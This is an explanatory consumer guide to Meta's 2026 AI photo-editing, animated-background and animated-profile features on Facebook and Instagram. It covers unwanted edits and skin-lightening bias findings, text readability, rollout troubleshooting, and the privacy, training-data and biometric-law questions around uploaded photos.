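Muse Image departs further from the 2022 design. Meta describes it as an agent that plans, uses tools and checks its drafts before it returns a picture. It edits the draft to fix small details and starts again if larger parts are wrong. This behaviour emerged in training, without Meta's engineers designing it, because it led to better pictures and therefore higher rewards. The engineers also found that letting the model reason for longer improved its pictures more than having it make several pictures and keep the best.

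Meta's other additions could help with unwanted changes. In the Meta AI app, users can circle or sketch on a picture Muse Image has made to show where the next change should go, and the model uses the earlier conversation as context. For example, a user can circle a bin in the background as well as name it. Some of the app's suggested presets would also suit old Memories, such as one that restores a family photo. If the old print has lost detail in a face, though, the model can only fill in plausible detail.

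According to Meta, Muse Image changes "exactly what the user asks for". On 5 July it ranked second for single-image editing in Arena's public votes. This is good evidence that people like its edits, but weaker evidence that it leaves the rest of the photo alone, because a voter who has never met the person in the photo may well prefer a version with smoother skin.

### One photo and three requests

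Suppose a photo shows a woman with a small dog outside a bakery. She has brown skin, short grey hair and round glasses, wears a yellow raincoat, and holds a white paper bag. The sign above the door reads "Rosa's Bakery".

| Request | Vague prompt | Precise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooler colours | "Make it cooler" | "Shift the colours of the whole photo slightly towards blue. Change nothing else." |
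| Beach backdrop | "Put her on a beach" | "Replace the street and bakery with a sandy beach under a cloudy sky. Keep the woman, her clothes, the bag and the dog as they are." |
| Anime style | "Make it anime" | "Redraw this as hand-drawn anime. Keep her brown skin, short grey hair, round glasses and yellow coat, the dog, and the words Rosa's Bakery on the sign." |

A request for cooler colours should leave every outline, the woman's expression and the lettering on the sign unchanged. Asking only for "cooler" is risky because the word can also mean more fashionable, and the model might add sunglasses. Her skin should turn slightly bluer along with everything else. If the white bag barely changes but her skin becomes clearly lighter, the model has done more than adjust the colours. The ordinary colour controls in a phone's photo editor are safer for this request because they calculate new colours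 from the old ones and can't redraw her features. Meta has not said whether its own Colors presets work this way or generate the picture again.

For the beach edit, the bakery and its sign should go, but the woman, her belongings and the dog should stay. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, treats preservation as relative to the instruction, so losing the sign is an error in the first request but part of the job in the second. Some changes that the prompt doesn't mention are also welcome, such as a shadow on the sand. In one of Brooks and colleagues' examples, adding boats to a landscape also added ripples to the water. The vague prompt leaves open whether a woman on a beach should still wear a raincoat. The precise one also specifies a cloudy sky, because the model would have to relight her face for bright sunshine, with more chances to alter it.

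An anime version changes nearly every pixel, so comparing it with the photo point by point is little use. It should still show one woman and one dog in the same poses, the same clothes and colours, and a readable sign. Her likeness depends on a few features such as her hair and glasses, which is why the precise prompt names them. Anime faces often have large eyes and smooth skin, so she may also look 30 years younger. If her age matters to her, she can include it in the prompt.

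Instagram advises writing prompts that are specific and detailed about the subject, lighting, composition, style and location. Its examples all describe what to add or change, not what to keep. For a photo of a person, saying what to keep is probably just as useful. This doesn't guarantee that the rest of the photo will stay the same, since Brooks and colleagues' model sometimes changed too much or failed to isolate the object in the instruction. The model also had trouble with counting and moving objects around, so "swap the dog and the bag" would have been a poor request at the time.

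### What testers of Meta's tool found

Two journalists tried Restyle on Instagram with photos of pets. In TechRadar's *How to use Instagram's new Restyle AI tool to reimagine your photos*, Eric Hal Schwartz took a portrait of his dog in a bandana and asked the tool to remove the bandana, then add a superhero costume. The tool dressed the dog as what he called "the most famous superhero in the world", which raises a trademark problem. He then wrote a more precise prompt, asking for an emblem related to space and dogs, and liked the result much better.

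The Sketch preset did not impress Schwartz, but he got a better result when he typed a request to make the picture look more like a comic book. Each edit took a few seconds, and he could tap a reload icon for a slightly different version or Undo to return to the previous one. Engadget's *Instagram Stories is getting new AI-powered editing tools* describes an edit that put a cat in space in a couple of seconds. The reviewer found the tool much faster and smoother than Meta's first image generator.

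These tests show that the tool is quick and that a second prompt can fix a poor first result. They tell us less about how well it handles photos of people, because viewers are much more likely to notice a slightly narrower nose on a friend than a slightly narrower muzzle on a dog. Both reviews also cover Instagram's version in its early months, and Facebook's may behave differently.

Schwartz made his edits one after another on the same picture. This is convenient, but if each edit starts from the previous result, any accidental change carries over into the next. Once users know what they want, it may be better to return to the original photo and request everything in one prompt.

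### Unwanted changes

Objects removed by mistake are easy to miss because the finished picture contains no sign of them. A model that removes a stranger from the background may also remove the lamp post beside him, or a friend's hand on someone's shoulder. Even *DLEBench* (2026), a benchmark for edits to small objects, does not count the loss of other objects as "over modification" when the instruction was to remove something, though it does count unrequested changes of style, such as a T-shirt becoming a hoodie.

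Errors in text are often more visible. A model that redraws a small shop sign in the background can produce letter-like shapes that don't spell anything. The June jerseys are an obvious place to check for such errors because they may carry a name, a number and a badge. Meta promises legible text from Muse Image, but its examples are guides and infographics that the model creates from scratch, which is a different task from preserving a sign in someone's photo.

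Clothing presets can also change a person's body shape. To replace a loose raincoat with a fitted jersey, the model has to invent the outline of the shoulders and waist, because the photo does not show them. It will probably base that outline on people wearing similar clothes in its training pictures, so the person may come out slimmer or more muscular without having asked for it.

*PaintBench* (2026) measured how far edits spread beyond the part of the picture that needed to change. It divides the number of pixels that changed by more than a small colour difference by the number that should have changed, so a perfect edit scores 1. When the edit had to cover at least 256 by 256 pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 picture, models changed about 1 to 8 times the necessary area. For edits smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, they changed about 50 to 1,400 times the necessary area.

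An edit that needs 500 pixels, roughly the size of a shirt button in a portrait, would change 25,000 pixels at the low end of that range and 700,000, or two-thirds of the picture, at the high end. The models tested include OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. *PaintBench* dates from June 2026, the month before Muse Image came out, so it is a fair guide to how capable editors behaved at the time. Many of the extra changes may be too slight to notice, but the result suggests that such a tool is a poor choice for fixing one small detail, because the model may regenerate much of the photo to do it.

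Changes to people need a different test, such as the one Seo and colleagues ran. They chose 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Three editing models applied 20 prompts to every portrait, producing 5,040 pictures. Half the prompts gave the person a job, such as executive, cleaner or fashion model, and the other half involved topics like ageing, disability or receiving free food. None mentioned race, skin colour or gender, so any change in these came from the model. Two AI models scored each picture from 1 to 5 on five questions.

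Skin became lighter in 62–71% of the edited pictures, depending on the editor. The share was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. The scores also indicated that apparent race changed without being requested in 14% of the edits to Indian portraits, compared with 1% for White ones.

In a separate test of two of the editors with 50 job prompts, 84% of one editor's results and 86% of the other's shifted the person's gender presentation towards the stereotype for the job. Brooks and colleagues had already noticed in 2022 that their model associated gender with being a doctor or flight attendant.

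Human raters saw the same pattern but a smaller effect. Thirty people rated 1,000 of the pictures, with three ratings per picture. On the skin-colour scale, 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin. For the 500 pictures made with the ordinary prompts, the three editors' average scores were 3.46 to 3.64 from the AI models and 3.18 to 3.22 from people. The human averages are only about a third as far from "no change", so the 62–71% figure may well overstate how often an ordinary viewer would notice lighter skin. The differences between racial groups remained statistically significant in the human ratings.

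The study doesn't cover Meta's models, and its prompts are unlike Facebook's presets. An executive's portrait may also have brighter lighting than the original snapshot, which would lighten the skin without any change to the person, and the researchers recommend measuring colour directly as a next step. For Restyle, the presets most worth checking are probably glowy and ethereal, since both may brighten the whole picture and make it hard to tell whether the lighting or the model lightened the skin. Users may not look closely either. *AI Edited My Face Without Asking*, in Marie Claire UK, offers the psychological explanation that people may not fully register subtle, automatic changes to their face, which can make the altered version seem more real.

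Seo and colleagues also tried to prevent these changes by starting the prompt with a description of the person's skin tone, facial structure, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features. With FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had altered people most, the score for unwanted change of race fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits and 1.23 for Indian ones, but only by 0.06 for White ones, where there was little to correct. The descriptions also lowered the score for carrying out the requested edit by an average of 0.43 points.

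This supports naming the woman's skin, hair and glasses in the anime prompt. But Seo and colleagues object that people whose faces the model tends to alter then have to describe themselves to get the result that others get automatically. Someone who taps a preset may not be able to add a description. The researchers would rather have image editors preserve such features unless the user asks for a change. Microsoft's Restyle Image, a similar tool for Copilot+ PCs, uses a second AI model to detect prominent faces so that it can preserve them. Meta has not described any such safeguard in Facebook's Restyle.

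## Adding an animated background, and what to do if a feature is missing

Animated backgrounds are the simplest of the February features to use because they don't involve a photo that the software could get wrong. The first three steps below follow Meta's instructions, and the fourth is a quick extra check.

1. Start a new text post in Feed.
2. Tap the rainbow A icon.
3. Choose a still or animated background, such as falling leaves or ocean waves.
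4. Write the message and watch the background move behind it for a few seconds before posting.

The multi-coloured "Aa" icon is older than the animated backgrounds. Guiding Tech's *How to Add Custom Backgrounds to a Facebook Post*, last updated in August 2024, describes the icon on the website and a menu entry called "Background Color" in the phone app. At that time, Facebook showed only a few designs at first, and the last icon in the row opened the rest. If only plain colours appear, it's worth opening the full gallery before concluding that the animated ones are missing.

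Meta gave no limits on length or attachments for animated backgrounds, so the best guide is the rules for the older, static ones. Publer's *Facebook Text Posts with Background*, written for users of a tool that schedules social media posts, puts Facebook's limit at 130 characters, the length of this message: "The bakery on Mill Street is closing on Saturday after 40 years. Come and say goodbye to Rosa before noon, and bring your own bag." When a post gets too long, Facebook replaces the background with plain white, according to Guiding Tech.

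Adding a photo or video also removes the background. The two guides differ on links. Guiding Tech says links remove it too, while Publer says a link stays in the post as plain text, without a preview. Publer adds that people can change the background of a published post but can't remove it. If that also applies to the new designs, someone could replace ocean waves with plain blue after posting.

### A menu of ready-made designs

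Facebook has offered coloured backgrounds since late 2016, according to Fortune (2017). ShortList's *Your Facebook feed is about to get a whole lot more colourful* (2017) reported that Facebook was adding patterns, animals and palm trees by June 2017. The February feature adds movement to these backgrounds, according to heise online's *Facebook gets more colorful*.

PPC Land and Global Dating Insights both present the backgrounds as AI-generated, but Meta doesn't mention a prompt for them or a model that creates a scene to match the post. Meta may have used AI to draw the designs in advance, but two people who pick ocean waves from the menu should still get the same animation, whatever they write.

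The older backgrounds came from a fixed list. Publer offers more than 70 of them, each with a number that can be used to add it to a scheduled post; one is a watermelon illustration. bundle.social's *List Facebook text background presets*, from a similar tool, sorts the designs into flat colours, gradients and illustrations, with no category for animated ones. This list is unofficial because Facebook doesn't provide one to such tools, so Facebook's own menu may still include animated backgrounds. People who schedule their posts may have to open Facebook itself to find them.

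Meta also promised seasonal backgrounds "in the future", but it appears to have named none by early December 2026. Falling leaves would suit autumn, but they were among the examples in February. A snowflake or pumpkin in the menu wouldn't show that the seasonal backgrounds had arrived either, because Facebook was already adding and removing still designs around festivals in 2024, according to Guiding Tech.

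### Keeping the words readable

Movement makes it harder to choose a background, since words that are clear at one moment may be hard to read a second later. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes, provide a way to measure this. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* defines the contrast between text and background as

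$$C=\frac{L_1+0.05}{L_2+0.05},\qquad L=0.2126R+0.7152G+0.0722B$$

- $C$ is the contrast ratio, from 1 (identical brightness) to 21 (black on white).
- $L$ is a colour's relative luminance, or brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. $L_1$ belongs to the lighter of the two colours and $L_2$ to the darker.
- $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the amounts of red, green and blue light, each from 0 to 1. Image files store these on a different scale, so a stored value $c$ (also from 0 to 1) first becomes $\left(\frac{c+0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}$, or $c/12.92$ if it is 0.04045 or less.
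- The 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen.

Green counts for about ten times as much as blue in this formula, so white letters have a contrast of 8.6 on pure blue but only 1.4 on pure green.

Ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5, and large text needs at least 3. In web design, text counts as large from about 24 pixels, or 18.5 pixels if it's bold. Facebook has long used bigger type on coloured backgrounds, so the minimum of 3 probably applies to most of these posts. A ratio of 4.5 is still worth aiming for when the readers are old. W3C gets that figure by multiplying 3 by 1.5, to make up for the contrast sensitivity that people lose with 20/40 vision, which is typical at around 80.

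An ocean scene with made-up brightness values shows what movement does to these ratios:

| Behind the letters | Luminance | White letters | Black letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep water | 0.05 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| Shallow water | 0.25 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Foam | 0.80 | 1.2 | 17.0 |

White letters are very clear until the foam appears, and black letters have the opposite problem, so neither colour keeps a contrast ratio of at least 3 throughout. By the formula, white text needs a background brightness of at most 0.30, and black text needs at least 0.10. If a scene stays within one of these limits, text in the matching colour is readable throughout, however much the scene moves.

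Only the area directly behind the letters affects how readable the text is, so W3C suggests that designers shade a varied background only around the words. Facebook may do this already, but Meta hasn't described how it colours or shades the text. People who post can't add shading, but they can pick another background if the text is hard to read.

For a casual post such as a birthday message, watching the preview at its lightest and darkest moments, with the phone's screen dimmed, will reveal most contrast problems. For an important notice, a free contrast checker can measure a screenshot taken when the text is hardest to read. A still background in a dark, even colour is safer for anything people need to read quickly, such as an address.

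### Stopping the motion

Movement can stop some readers from concentrating, even when the text has good contrast. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.2 Pause, Stop, Hide (Level A)*, readers must be able to pause, stop or hide motion that starts by itself, lasts more than five seconds and appears alongside other content, unless the motion is essential. Continuous movement can seriously distract people with attention deficit disorders and hinder those who read slowly. W3C chose five seconds because it is long enough to attract attention but short enough for a reader to wait out.

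A leaf falling behind a written joke is hardly essential, and a background that starts when someone scrolls to it counts as starting by itself. Meta hasn't said how long the backgrounds move or whether they repeat. A three-second loop that plays once wouldn't need a control to stop it, but the same loop on endless repeat would, because the movement never ends. Freezing the picture only while a finger rests on it wouldn't be enough, because the motion must stay stopped while the reader does something else.

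Facebook has settings that might stop the animation, though none of the guides to them mentions text backgrounds. Android Authority's *How to Stop Videos from Auto Playing on Facebook* describes a switch called "Autoplay animations" on the computer version, under Settings & privacy > Settings > Media. In the phone app, the same Media menu has the option "Never Autoplay Videos". The computer setting looks more promising because its name mentions animations. The app's option may work if Facebook plays the backgrounds as videos, but perhaps not if the app draws the movement itself. The only way to find out is to change the setting, return to an animated post and see if it stays still.

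Apple's phones have a switch under Motion in the Accessibility settings that turns off animated images. iDownloadBlog's *How to automatically pause animated images when browsing the web* recommends it for Safari. The switch might help someone who reads Facebook in Safari, if the backgrounds use a suitable image format, but it is less likely to help in the Facebook app.

After Facebook introduced 3D photos in 2018, it offered a "Reduce Motion" option that limited their movement as people scrolled, according to Adweek's *Facebook*. Meta doesn't appear to have announced an equivalent for animated text backgrounds. Its main accessibility page lists captions, keyboard shortcuts and support for screen readers, but no motion control. People who find a background unreadable or can't stop it moving can report the problem through the form on Meta's *Accessibility feedback* page, which gives low colour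 contrast as an example.

### Why two people see different menus

In a gradual rollout, a company turns a feature on for some accounts before others, though the code may already be in everyone's app. When the app opens, it fetches a list of the features turned on for that account and hides the rest, so two people with the same phone and the same version of Facebook can see different menus.

Meta hasn't described how it staged the release of the February features, but software companies often give each account a fixed number from 0 to 99. To release a feature to 5% of accounts, the company turns it on for those numbered 0 to 4. It watches for crashes and complaints, then raises the percentage. Reinstalling the app doesn't help under this system, because the number belongs to the account. Asking friends is also an unreliable way to check whether the release has started. If 5% of accounts, chosen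 at random, have the feature, there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that nobody in a group of 20 has it.

Companies can also release a feature on some devices before others. Facebook's original coloured backgrounds started on Android and took four months to reach iPhones and the desktop site, according to Fortune. During that time, people on other devices could see the coloured posts but couldn't make them, Digital Trends reported. Seeing a friend's animated post in Feed therefore doesn't prove that the option should be in a user's own menu.

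Reports from February disagree about how far each feature had got:

| Source | Profile pictures | Restyle | Text backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Rolling out | Rolling out | Rolling out gradually |
| heise online | Rolling out gradually | Rolling out gradually | Rolling out gradually |
| PPC Land | Available worldwide, app and website | Available worldwide, app and website | Available worldwide, app and website, but arriving gradually |
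| Kata | Still rolling out on 18 February | No timing given | No timing given |

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "rolling out", which can describe a launch that takes an afternoon or months. Meta used "gradually" only for text backgrounds, but heise online applied it to all three features. That may be a loose reading, but Kata's advice to check back in a few days for animated profile pictures suggests that those didn't reach everyone at once either. PPC Land's "globally" is consistent with the other reports only if it means that Meta excluded no country.

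### What to check

For a missing text background, start with the post itself. An attached photo or a long message may be all that is hiding the menu. After that, these checks run roughly from the easiest to fix to the hardest, and apply to all three features:

1. **App version.** Update Facebook from the phone's app store, then close and reopen it. An old version may not contain the feature at all. On Android, make sure that the app isn't Facebook Lite, a separate, smaller app with fewer features.
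2. **Phone or web.** Try the same account in the app and on the website. Meta's instructions refer to tapping and to the camera roll, so the phone is the better place to look first.
3. **Country.** With no official list to consult, other users are the best guide. A friend in the same country who has the feature rules out a national block. If nobody there seems to have it, Meta may have restricted it by country, as it did with Instagram's newer effects.
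4. **Account type.** Someone who manages a Page should switch to their personal profile and look again, or the other way round. Publer's guide restricts background posts to Pages, but this concerns posts made through its own tool. Personal profiles had coloured backgrounds long before.
5. **Age.** Meta could treat teenagers' accounts differently without having announced it, so it is worth checking that the birth date on the account is correct. An age limit would make more sense for Restyle, which accepts free prompts, than for a menu of leaves and waves.

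If everything was in order in February, the remaining explanation was that the rollout hadn't reached the account yet. That is less likely in December, ten months later, because the original coloured backgrounds took only four months to reach every main version of Facebook. Meta appears to have published no completion date, so a slow rollout is still possible, but a restriction on the account or an unannounced change to the menu is now at least as likely.

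## What happens to the photos and prompts

Suppose Ana has a photo of herself, her brother and his six-year-old daughter. She has never posted it, but wants to turn it into an anime drawing for a Facebook Story. Meta appears to have published no privacy terms specifically for Restyle or animated profile pictures, so what it may do with Ana's photo depends on its general privacy policy, its AI terms and some older notices about editing faces. Meta's main terms of service make the AI terms apply to anyone who uses its AI features, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms.

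### Access to the photos on a phone

Ana can give Facebook one photo without letting it look through the others. People easily confuse sharing a single photo with two broader kinds of access. One is the phone's permission for the app to open the camera roll. The other is camera roll sharing suggestions, a feature that looks through the camera roll and suggests things to post.

| What the user does | What it gives Facebook | How to reverse it |
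|---|---|---|
| Picks one photo to post or edit | That photo | Delete the post, though Meta may keep a copy for some time |
| Allows the app to open the camera roll | The ability to open every photo the permission covers | Change the permission in the phone's settings |
| Opts in to sharing suggestions | Photos and videos nobody has chosen to post, which Meta uploads and analyses | Turn the feature off in Facebook's camera roll settings |

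The phone's permission determines which photos the app can open, but granting it doesn't mean that Facebook uploads them. Current iPhones and Android phones let people limit the permission to selected photos, which should be enough for restyling one picture. Which?'s *Facebook could be accessing your photos* explains how to turn off the suggestions. Turning them off doesn't withdraw the phone's permission, so anyone who wants to end both has to change two settings.

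Meta launched the suggestions in the US and Canada in October 2025, after a test that summer, and in the EU and UK in April 2026. The feature searches for good photos among the screenshots and receipts, then makes collages and videos from those photos. It also uses dates and the people or objects in the photos, according to BusinessGhana's *Facebook is asking to do this to your photos*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story from June 2025.

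PPC Land's *Facebook introduces AI-powered photo suggestions and automatic collages* quotes the opt-in screen. There, Meta promises that "Only you can see suggestions" and that it won't use the media for ads targeting, but adds that it will check the media for safety. The first promise seems to concern other Facebook users. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect on 23 July, Meta may use camera roll content for safety work. Some of that work involves human reviewers, who could in principle see a photo that Ana never posted.

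Sources disagree about whether Facebook's "Camera Roll Cloud Processing" is on by default. *Is Facebook Scanning Your Camera Roll?*, from N.C. Cooperative Extension, a public advice service in North Carolina, warns that it is on for all users. Meta has described the feature as opt-in at every launch, most recently in June 2026, and PPC Land's account of the consent screen supports this. Some people may have tapped "allow" months ago and forgotten. On an iPhone, the switch is under Menu > Settings > Camera Roll Sharing Suggestions.

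The Memories page can add to the confusion because it shows both older posts and sharing suggestions. The older posts are already on Facebook, so showing them doesn't require access to the camera roll. But the suggestions may include photos that their owner has never posted.

### Whether Meta can use a restyled photo to improve its AI

Meta's *New Facebook Feature Suggests Edits and Collages to Share* (2025) promised Americans and Canadians that the company doesn't use camera roll media to improve its AI, "unless you choose to edit this media with our AI tools, or share". Meta spokesperson Mari Melguizio clarified in a statement to The Verge, quoted in PetaPixel's *Meta Wants Its AI to Learn From Your Camera Roll* (2025), that Meta doesn't use photos the feature uploads for suggestions to improve its AI, but may do so if someone edits the suggestions with its AI tools or publishes them to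 Facebook.

A restyled photo falls within this exception. If Ana starts from a suggestion and applies the anime preset, Meta may use the photo even if she never posts the result. PetaPixel objects that people who use the feature as Meta intends are giving Meta training material. This is a fair reading, though the promise still protects the photos they leave alone, which for most people will be nearly all of them.

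The promise covers photos that the suggestions feature uploads. If Ana picks the photo herself, the privacy policy is the better guide. Under that policy, Meta can develop and improve AI using public content and people's interactions with its AI features, including the content they exchange with those features. Meta counts "AI creative tools" among these features, and Restyle is almost certainly one of them. So choosing the photo by hand makes little difference, and Ana should assume that Meta may use both the photo and the prompt, though it doesn't necessarily train on every picture people edit.

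Meta worded the exception differently for the EU and UK. According to Meta's *Now Rolling Out* (2026), the company doesn't use camera roll photos there to improve AI unless people "publish or share them in interactions with any AI at Meta feature". This version doesn't mention editing, but giving a photo to Restyle probably counts as sharing it with an AI feature. Whether publishing a photo without using AI would count is less clear. The North American version is also unclear, because "or share" could include a photo that Ana shows only to friends, while the privacy policy mentions only public content.

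An animated profile picture is more exposed than a Story for friends because Meta treats profile pictures as public. The clip may therefore count as both public content and the product of an AI interaction. *Muse Image* (2026), Meta's summary of the training data for its newer image model, lists publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook.

Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train AI on adults' public content and on people's interactions with Meta AI, and that Europeans could object to the use of their public data. A 2025 copy of Meta's objection form also covers interactions with AI features. An objection applies to future development, so it is best to send it before uploading anything. It also applies to every account in the same Accounts Centre, the settings page where people link their Meta accounts. The US had no such opt-out for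 public posts when the art magazine Hyperallergic reported on the camera roll test in 2025.

### What Meta does with the face

The TechCrunch story from June 2025 quotes Meta's AI terms at the time, under which users agreed that Meta would analyse the images they shared, "including facial features, using AI". Meta said the analysis was for summarising, modifying and generating images. A fuller copy of the story, *Facebook is asking to use Meta AI on photos*, adds that the terms gave Meta's AIs the right to "retain and use" personal information people had shared.

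Meta has since revised those terms. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, from a newsletter about changes to terms of service, found in 2026 that six bans had disappeared from the global version, including one on scraping faces to build recognition databases. The newsletter's next issue, *Smaller Changes*, reported that Meta had put the six bans into its acceptable use policy and split the AI terms into versions for the UK, Brazil, the European Economic Area and everywhere else. Someone checking the rules on faces should open the version for their region.

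Meta's *Generative AI Editing Disclosures*, a notice for Instagram marked 2024, gives the most specific account of face editing. Meta may collect the location, orientation and "topology" (roughly, the shape) of the face in the photo. It uses this information only to make the edited picture, then promptly deletes it. Facebook's tools may well work the same way, but Meta wrote the notice for Instagram features such as Backdrop, two years before Restyle reached Facebook.

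Another notice, Meta's *AI Disclosures* (2024), covers pictures that Meta AI generates of people from photos they provide of themselves. The software turns these photos into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the person's appearance, and uses it to generate a similar face. Meta deletes the embedding within seconds and says it can't be used to identify anyone.

When people add extra photos to improve such pictures, Meta also compares embeddings to check that all the photos show the same person, and again deletes the embeddings within seconds (Meta, 2025). Meta has not described an identity check like this for Restyle or animated profile pictures.

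These deletion promises cover measurements of the face, not the photo itself. Under the 2024 disclosures, Meta may also use the images people provide to evaluate how well the technology performed. Even if Meta deletes "face data" within seconds, it may keep the photo longer.

### Partners, viewers and deletion

Meta says it doesn't sell personal information, but it does share some with service providers, outside researchers and others. Meta's previous *Privacy Policy* (2025) also lists "AI integrations" among these third parties. For the Meta AI and Vibes apps, Meta says that when the AI can't answer a query, it sends the user's messages and general information, such as their region, to "select partners". This explanation fits questions better than photo edits, and it doesn't make clear whether an uploaded photo could be sent too or whether the practice applies to Restyle on Facebook.

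Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* reports that in December 2025 Facebook removed a statement that it wouldn't give third parties identifying information, such as a username, unless people included it in their messages to the AI. Users can no longer rely on that assurance, though its removal doesn't prove that Meta now shares usernames.

Under the 2024 disclosures, when someone shares an image that Meta AI has generated of them, Meta may also show the prompt. If Restyle does the same, people who see the finished picture could read a prompt such as "make my brother look less drunk" and learn what the user wanted to hide.

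Ana's Story disappears after 24 hours, but Meta gives no similar deadline for deleting the original photo, the prompt or any drafts she rejected. Meta decides case by case how long to keep information, based on whether it needs it for its products, legal obligations or other purposes such as preventing harm. It sometimes keeps information for an extended period. ConductAtlas' comparison of the December 2025 and July 2026 policies shows only small wording changes in this part.

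Ana can delete a post or her whole account, and download a copy of her information. Americans may also have a legal right to request deletion, depending on where they live, according to Meta's *United States Regional Privacy Notice* (2025). None of this undoes earlier training, because deleting a photo from a server doesn't change the values in a network that has already learned from it.

### How AI interactions affect ads

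Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's interactions with its generative AI features to choose the posts and ads they see. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking and then sees hiking groups or ads for boots. Its examples involve text and voice chats, but the policy covers AI features in general. If Ana used the Wardrobe preset to put on a football jersey, Meta could plausibly treat that as an interest in football, and a beach prompt might lead to holiday ads. Meta hasn't confirmed that it infers interests from photo edits.

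The change has several limits:

- **Region.** Meta introduced it in "most regions" but didn't name the ones it left out. Its current help page still has the phrase "Depending on your region". The separate AI terms for the UK, Brazil and Europe don't show that those places are exempt.
- **Sensitive topics.** Meta doesn't use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to show ads. It gave this assurance for conversations, so it is less clear what happens when a photo shows a wheelchair or a headscarf.
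- **Unlinked WhatsApp accounts.** If someone hasn't added their WhatsApp account to Accounts Center, Meta doesn't use their AI interactions there to personalise its other apps.
- **Camera roll photos.** Meta promises not to use these for ads targeting. The promise comes with the sharing suggestions, and may not cover a prompt that Ana types about one of the photos.

The privacy policy is less reassuring about camera roll photos. It lists content from "your camera roll settings" among the information that Meta may use to personalise its products and ads. The list covers many products and only describes what Meta could use, so the specific promise is probably the better guide. The policy would be clearer if it repeated the exception.

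Ads Preferences lets people adjust the ads they see, and Accounts Center controls which accounts Meta combines. The announcement mentions no setting that keeps AI interactions out of ad personalisation. The American right to opt out of targeted advertising may not keep them out either, because the control Meta offers for it on its own apps mainly concerns activity information from ad partners. Someone who doesn't want a photo edit to influence their ads can use an editor that Meta doesn't own.

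### Photos of other people and children

Ana's photo shows two people who haven't agreed to anything. Under Meta's 2024 notice on Instagram's editing tools, users promise not to edit any photo "in which a person other than you appears". Taken literally, that promise rules out her photo and most holiday and wedding photos.

Meta's later advertising seems to conflict with the 2024 rule. When it launched Muse Image in July 2026, Meta suggested using it to erase a photobomber, which involves editing a picture of someone else, and to restore an old family photo. The 2024 rule may not apply to the newer tools, or Meta may not enforce it. Either way, permission from the people in the picture is the safest basis for editing it. For the six-year-old, that means asking a parent, since Ana isn't one.

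Meta's European training rules also give children limited protection. Meta trains on public content "shared by adults", which describes the person who posts a photo and doesn't exclude a child who appears in it. Meta's objection form warns that the company may still process information about people who object, or who don't use its products at all, if they appear in an image that someone else shares publicly. If Ana's brother objects to AI training and she then posts the family photo publicly, his objection won't necessarily keep his face out of the training data.

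### Biometric privacy law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act is one of the strictest American laws on face data. It requires companies to obtain written, informed consent before collecting biometric data and to publish a schedule for deleting it, and it bans them from selling it. ConductAtlas lists damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Texas also has a law on capturing biometric identifiers.

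It's debatable whether editing a face falls under these laws. Software can measure the position of someone's eyes and mouth without identifying the person, and Meta stresses that its face data can't identify anyone. Yet in its 2024 disclosures, Meta also asks users to waive any claims under the Illinois and Texas laws, so its lawyers evidently saw some risk. Deleting the data within seconds makes a leak less likely, but doesn't settle whether Meta needed consent to collect it.

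A waiver from Ana would cover only claims by her or on her behalf. Her brother hasn't waived anything, and she normally couldn't sign for his daughter. This is probably one reason Meta tells people in its notices to use photos that show only themselves.

These laws have affected Meta's photo effects before. Biometric Update's *Meta temporarily cuts photo filters to sidestep biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that Meta turned off some avatars and filters in Illinois and Texas in 2022, while denying that they used facial recognition. Meta appears to have announced no such restriction for the February 2026 features, so the 2022 shutdown doesn't show that they are unavailable in either state.

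EU data protection law makes a similar distinction. It gives special protection to biometric data that a company processes to identify a particular person, and usually requires explicit consent for that processing. Turning Ana into an anime character may not meet that definition. That depends largely on what Meta's software does with the face, which Meta has described only in general terms. But a recognisable photo is still personal data, even if no software measures the face, so Meta needs a legal basis for using it. The people in the photo also have rights over it, including in some cases a right to object.

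### The Instagram option that lasted three days

In July 2026, Meta briefly let people make AI pictures of others without uploading a photo. When it launched Muse Image in the Meta AI app on 7 July, users could type @ and the name of a public Instagram account. The model could then use that account's posts and reels to generate new pictures of the person.

The option was on by default for every public account. Anyone who didn't want it had to find the setting and turn it off, and Meta didn't notify people when someone used their pictures, according to *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026) by the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American organisation that helps victims of identity crime. *Ex-Muse Me?* describes a test in which a CNET reporter put a colleague's face on a pirate in less than a minute. The colleague didn't know until the reporter told her.

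Critics objected to both the default and the risk of misuse. Sandy Times' *Why did Meta disable its deepfake AI tool* reports that Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation called the option an obvious tool for scammers. She argued that people shouldn't have to "jump through hoops" to protect their likeness. SAG-AFTRA, the union for American actors and other performers, warned its members about digital replicas made without consent and urged them to change their settings. Its members also have money at stake because they earn a living partly from their faces.

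Meta withdrew the option on 10 July. The company said it had wanted to provide "a useful creative tool" and let people control whether others could use their public content in this way, but that the feature had "missed the mark". Moon (2026) covered the withdrawal for Engadget in *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images*.

The setting Meta pointed to gave Instagram users control only if they knew about it, and few could have heard of it in three days. People who posted a holiday photo publicly had agreed to let strangers see it, not to let them generate new pictures of the person in it. The critics had the stronger case, and SAG-AFTRA called the withdrawal the responsible choice.

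The rest of Muse Image stayed available, and Meta's summary of the model's training data still lists public Instagram posts. Meta didn't say in its short statement what would happen to pictures that people had already made.

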